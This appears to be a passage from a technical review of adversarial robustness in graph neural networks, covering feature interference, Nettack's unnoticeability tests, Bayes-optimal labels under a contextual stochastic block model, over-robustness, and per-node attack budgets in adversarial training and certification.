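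*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) measures how much features overlap inside GCNs, GATs and Graph Isomorphism Networks (GINs). It treats a feature as a direction in a network's representation that supports a prediction, such as whether a node has a neighbour of a given type. In one artificial task with 16 classes, each graph is a chain of 20 nodes of various types, and class $k$ is present if two adjacent nodes both have type $k$.

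As the last hidden layer widened, the overlap between features first fell, then rose when the width was close to 16, and then fell again. In wide networks, the features of whole graphs were close to the best possible arrangement, but the features of individual nodes often overlapped about as much as random directions would.

In a second task, the labels depended on which cycle lengths, from three to six, a graph contained. The networks had 16 dimensions, enough to keep the four cycle features at right angles. Yet with average pooling, 88% of GCNs had at least one pair of cycle features with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in absolute value, compared with 64% of GATs and 44% of GINs. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to message passing. A GNN detects cycles through short walks that return to their starting point, and cycles of similar length share many of these walks.

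The features interfere as they would in superposition, though this isn't superposition in the strict sense because the network has more dimensions than features. If the directions for triangles and squares have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a change that raises the reading for triangles by 1 also raises the reading for squares by 0.9. Features in a GNN can therefore interfere because of how the network computes them, even when it has enough dimensions to keep them separate.

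Pertl and colleagues were studying interpretability and did not set out to test attacks, so the link to adversarial examples is still a conjecture. It may not carry over from ordinary networks. In Gorton and Lewis's small artificial networks, vulnerability had a 0.99 correlation with the number of features per dimension, but the evidence from trained image classifiers is more mixed. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for the best attack doesn't by itself show that superposition is the cause.

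The chain task would be a good way to test whether interference makes GNNs fragile. The rule for the correct answer is known, so researchers could recompute the answer after every change and discard attacks that altered it. They could then train GNNs of many widths and attack each one. If interference does make them fragile, vulnerability should fall as the networks get wider, rise near a width of 16, and then fall again.

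## When a changed edge changes the right answer

When an attack flips the predicted topic of a Cora paper, researchers count the new prediction as a mistake, which assumes that the correct topic has stayed the same. For an image, the limit on pixel changes makes this assumption safe. On a graph, Nettack's budget of degree plus two lets an attacker replace a paper's whole neighbourhood with papers on another topic. If links are evidence about topics, the altered graph may support the other topic, in which case it is reasonable for the network's prediction to change.

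For some graph tasks, a computer can determine whether a changed edge changes the right answer, though no rule can do this when the task is to predict a paper's topic. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) examines networks that count how often a small pattern, such as a cycle of four nodes, occurs in a graph. The true count is known after any change, so the researchers can restrict an attack to changes that leave the count the same.

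### Tests of unnoticeable change

Nettack uses two tests as substitutes, a statistical one for edges and a fixed rule for words. The test for edges relies on the fact that in many networks the share of nodes with degree $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. Zügner and colleagues fit this curve to the degrees in the original graph, to those in the altered graph, and to both sets pooled together. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

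$$\Lambda = 2\left(\ell_{\text{original}}+\ell_{\text{altered}}-\ell_{\text{pooled}}\right)$$

Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. This limit is less strict than it seems, because nearly every node in the altered graph keeps its old degree, which keeps $\Lambda$ small. Two independent samples from the same power law would exceed the limit 95% of the time.

The test for words considers which words have appeared together in some paper. Let $S_u$ be the set of words in paper $u$, let $d_j$ be the number of words that have appeared alongside word $j$, and let $E_{ij}=1$ if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together. Nettack may add word $i$ only if

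$$\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{d_j}$$

Specialised words have a small $d_j$ and so carry the most weight. Suppose a paper contains one word that has appeared with 10 others and one that has appeared with 1,000. Nettack may add a new word that has appeared with the specialised word, but not one that has appeared only with the common word. It may delete any word, since a deletion creates no new combination of words.

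These tests measure whether a change looks normal, not whether it alters the correct label. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) give a simple counterexample in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They replace one link between two neural-network papers and another between two theory papers with two links that each join one of the neural-network papers to one of the theory papers. Every paper has as many links as before, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without changing any degree.

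The tests aren't very good at detecting attacks either. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined Nettack's degree test and three others, which compare degrees, clustering, or the similarity of nodes to their neighbours. They generated four times as many false edges for Cora as the attack needed, then kept the ones that affected each test's score least. This lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, but reduced the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points. Attacks adapted to avoid a test had to change more than 10% of the edges before the difference became significant at the usual 5% level. That level corresponds to a $\Lambda$ of 3.84, so some of these attacks would exceed Nettack's own limit sooner.

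Jo and colleagues propose replacing the fixed tests with a network trained to recognise false edges, which is harder to evade. This is a better test of whether a defender would notice an attack, but it doesn't show whether the attack changes the right answer. An obviously false citation can leave a paper's topic clear, while several plausible ones can make another topic more likely.

### A random graph with a known best answer

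Gosch and colleagues therefore generated their own graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, in which labels, features and edges all follow known probabilities. A coin toss gives each node one of two classes. The node's features come from a bell curve whose centre depends on the class. Each pair of nodes gets an edge with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't.

Because the probabilities are known, Bayes' theorem gives the most likely label of a new node from its features, its edges and the labels of the other nodes. A Bayes classifier, which always picks this label, has the lowest possible error rate. Gosch and colleagues treat its answer as correct before and after an attack.

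Suppose that the two classes are the same size and the features carry no information. If the new node has $s$ neighbours in class $c$ and $o$ in the other class, the log-odds in favour of $c$ are

$$\log\frac{P(y=c)}{P(y\neq c)} = (s-o)\,\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

Each neighbour in $c$ multiplies the odds by the same factor, and each neighbour in the other class divides the odds by that factor. Gosch and colleagues used graphs of 1,000 nodes with $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, which gives a node about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it, as in Cora. With these values, the factor is $p/q=4.2$.

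If a node has four neighbours, all in its own class, the odds that it belongs to that class are more than 300 to 1. Adding four edges to nodes in the other class makes the odds even, and adding a fifth makes the other class 4.2 times as likely. In general, a node with $d$ neighbours, all in its own class, changes its most likely label after $d+1$ such edges are added. A node with $s$ neighbours in its own class and $o$ in the other needs only $s-o+1$.

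Nettack's original budget of degree plus two is therefore always at least one edge more than is needed to change the correct label in this setting. Gosch and colleagues proved that adding edges to the other class and deleting edges within the node's own class are equally effective, and that no other kind of attack can change the correct label with fewer changes.

A single false edge is unlikely to change the right answer for a well-connected node. One was enough to fool a GCN on a Cora paper whose 12 neighbours all shared its class. Under the block model, 12 neighbours in the original class and one in another give odds of more than seven million to one in favour of the original class, so the network was wrong unless the real graph differs enormously from the model.

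### How often an attack changes the most likely label

Informative features make a label harder to change. Gosch and colleagues varied the distance $K$ between the centres of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of a feature. They added edges to nodes of the other class until the budget ran out, then computed the most likely label again. The last four columns give the percentage of test nodes whose most likely label changed:

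| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, with edges | 1 edge | 3 edges | Degree | Degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3 | 58.5 | 75.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The log-odds explain the decline from top to bottom. Features typical of a node's class add $K^2/2$ to the log-odds, while each neighbour adds 1.44. The features are therefore worth about a third of a neighbour when $K=1$, three neighbours when $K=3$ and nearly nine when $K=5$.

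These are percentages of nodes, so they don't show what fraction of permitted changes would alter a label. They also come from edges chosen only by class, but edges selected by an actual attack have a similar effect. With $K=1$ and a budget of degree plus two, the edges selected by Nettack changed the most likely label of 90% of nodes.

Some early attacks may have changed the right answer as well as the prediction. Nettack left only 1% of its Cora-ML targets correctly classified, but it could make as many changes as the target's degree plus two, so some targets may have ended up with neighbourhoods that really did point to another topic. The single-edge results are much less open to this doubt. Testing every possible single edge found one that flipped the prediction for about 80% of the nodes in Cora, whereas in the block model one edge changes the most likely label of at most 14% of nodes.

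### Over-robustness

If a change to the graph alters the correct label, a good classifier should change its answer. Gosch and colleagues call a prediction over-robust when it stays the same despite such a change. They compare a classifier $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, here the Bayes classifier, and the two must agree on the original graph. The altered graph is an adversarial example if only $f$ changes its answer, and an over-robust example if only $g$ does.

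To measure over-robustness, they count how many changed edges a prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree, and average over all nodes to get $R(f)$. They then repeat the count but stop at the point where the most likely label changes, which gives $R(f,g)$. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

Suppose a node has four same-class neighbours, and a network's answer for it stays the same after eight false edges are added. Only robustness to the first four is legitimate, so half of the total is over-robustness.

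The table shows this share for $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to each node's degree. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. GR-BCD computes its gradients on the network under attack. Label propagation ignores features and spreads known labels along the edges.

| Classifier | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, own features only | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |
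| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Label propagation | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| GAT with label propagation | 20.5% | 6.8% | 4.0% |

The ordinary network doesn't use edges, so no structural perturbation can change its prediction. This makes it perfectly robust by the usual measure, but here that is a defect, because the edges contain most of the evidence.

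The GCN's result under the weak attack shows that it takes only features from its neighbours. The Bayes classifier uses their labels, so five new neighbours from the other class count as five pieces of evidence, whatever their features are. If those five have features like the target's own, the GCN's prediction may hardly change, whereas one neighbour with extreme features can reverse it. The same GCN can therefore be too sensitive to some edges and not sensitive enough to others.

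Label propagation gives the network the missing information. It starts from a table $Y$ that holds the known labels, with the GNN's predictions filling the gaps, and repeats the step

$$F^{(t)} = \beta\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}\,F^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,Y$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees and $\beta$ sets how much each node takes from its neighbours. This reduced over-robustness in every row of the table that allows a comparison. At $K=0.5$ it also raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%, close to the best possible 90.3%. At $K=5$, where the edges are hardly needed, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 96.0% to 94.7%.

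Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its degree test on synthetic graphs whose degrees follow a power law, and measured almost the same over-robustness either way.

The choice of attack matters more. Under strong attacks, the usual measure of robustness and the corrected one rank the networks in nearly the same order. Under a weak attack that adds random edges to nodes of the other class, label propagation is the least robust method by the usual measure but the most robust by the corrected one for $K$ up to 0.5. A study that uses only weak attacks may therefore rate a defence highly because it ignores the graph.

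Over-robustness has a counterpart in image classification. Gosch and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues on alterations that change what a picture shows without changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues could ask people for the correct label.

### Accuracy and robustness for a newly added node

The theory of non-robust features implies that robustness costs accuracy. Gosch and colleagues proved that no such conflict exists for a node newly added to a fully labelled graph, provided that the Bayes classifier defines the correct answer. They consider a classifier $f$ that minimises

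$$\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{over}}(f,g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error rate and the other two terms are the probabilities that an attacker can find an adversarial or an over-robust example. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ can have any values that aren't negative. If the Bayes classifier is among the available choices and exact ties between classes have probability zero, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier.

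The proof starts from the fact that the Bayes classifier has, by definition, the lowest possible error rate. Because it is also the reference, it agrees with the reference on every graph, altered or not, so both robustness terms are zero. Any classifier that differs from it on more than a negligible set of graphs has a higher error rate and can't make up for this in the robustness terms.

A classifier can have no adversarial or over-robust examples and still be inaccurate. One that always gives the opposite of the Bayes classifier's answer has the highest possible error rate, but it has no such examples because both definitions require a correct prediction on the original graph.

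The theorem's conclusion depends largely on how it defines the correct answer. In the earlier example of images with a coarse and a faint measurement, the most accurate classifier switched classes when an attacker lowered the faint measurement by 0.12. If the Bayes classifier defines the correct answer, then the correct answer changed too, and the altered image isn't an adversarial example. A person looking at the picture would disagree, and if that person decides what is correct, accuracy and robustness conflict again. The theorem also doesn't show that a GCN can represent the Bayes classifier or that training would find it.

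### From synthetic graphs to real ones

The same difficulty arises on real graphs, where the most likely label can differ from the true one. A false citation in a database doesn't change what a paper is about. If a fraudster adds links to honest users, the account is still fraudulent, so the site's operator wants the prediction to stay the same. Gosch and colleagues consider a different case, in which an attacker takes over an honest account and uses it for something else. The account's true class has then changed, and a network that still classifies it as honest is harmfully over-robust.

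Even when the true label stays the same, the block model shows when the graph no longer contains enough evidence to recover that label. An error on such a graph is not a flaw in the classifier unless the classifier has some other way to tell which edges are false.

A paper's words can help show whether changing its edges has also changed the right answer. When Zhu and colleagues attacked a GCN on PubMed, it misclassified nearly all the targets, but an ordinary neural network that used only the words still classified most of them correctly. Most of the GCN's errors were therefore real failures. The words alone were a less reliable guide on Cora, so it is less clear how many of the errors there were real failures.

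The block model also treats every edge as an independent clue, but two papers by the same group may cite the same work for the same reason. Its node degrees vary less than those in many real networks, though Gosch and colleagues found similar over-robustness in a model with a few highly connected hubs. The block model does match Cora in that most nodes have two to five links, which is why a small budget is so powerful.

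Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for Cora-ML, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for signs of over-robustness there. They linked each paper in the dataset to papers of one other class, starting with the most similar, and counted how many links it took to change a GCN's prediction. Among papers that started with a single link, the median prediction withstood more than ten added links. Adding label propagation made the most robust predictions easier to change and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 87.1% to 86.7%.

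They conjecture that the most stable predictions are over-robust. They may be right, but the words in a real paper can justify considerable stability. In the block model with $K=5$, features typical of the class outweigh eight false neighbours, so a prediction that does not change despite them is correct.

### Later use of the idea

Jo and colleagues note that this analysis is difficult to extend to real graphs because it needs a known best classifier. Later work has instead drawn a practical rule about attack budgets from it. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) observed that attacks on many nodes at once usually limited only the total number of changed edges across the graph. The attacker could therefore replace the entire neighbourhood of some nodes, and many successfully attacked nodes had more edges changed than they originally had.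 Their attack, LR-BCD, adds a limit for each node, usually half its degree rounded down.

In the block model with uninformative features, changes within this limit cannot alter the most likely label of a node with at least three quarters of its neighbours in its own class. The limit also allows no changes at a node with only one link, so the test leaves out some of the most fragile nodes.

The limit matters for training too. In a demonstration on a small social network, adversarial training without a limit for each node produced a GNN that almost ignored the edges. With the limit, the network became robust and still used them. On Cora-ML, a GPR-GNN trained with the limit was 74.4% accurate after LR-BCD changed a number of edges equal to 25% of those at the target nodes, compared with 48.5% for an ordinary GCN. The two were about equally accurate on the unaltered graph.

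Robustness guarantees still mostly rely on counting changed edges. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide a graph's edges among many networks, add predicted links to each part and let the networks vote. A false edge can affect only one network, so a large enough majority guarantees that a given number of changed edges won't alter the result. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether those changes also alter the correct label. If a paper has two links, a guarantee against ten changed edges also covers graphs where both links are removed and eight new ones connect it to papers on another topic.
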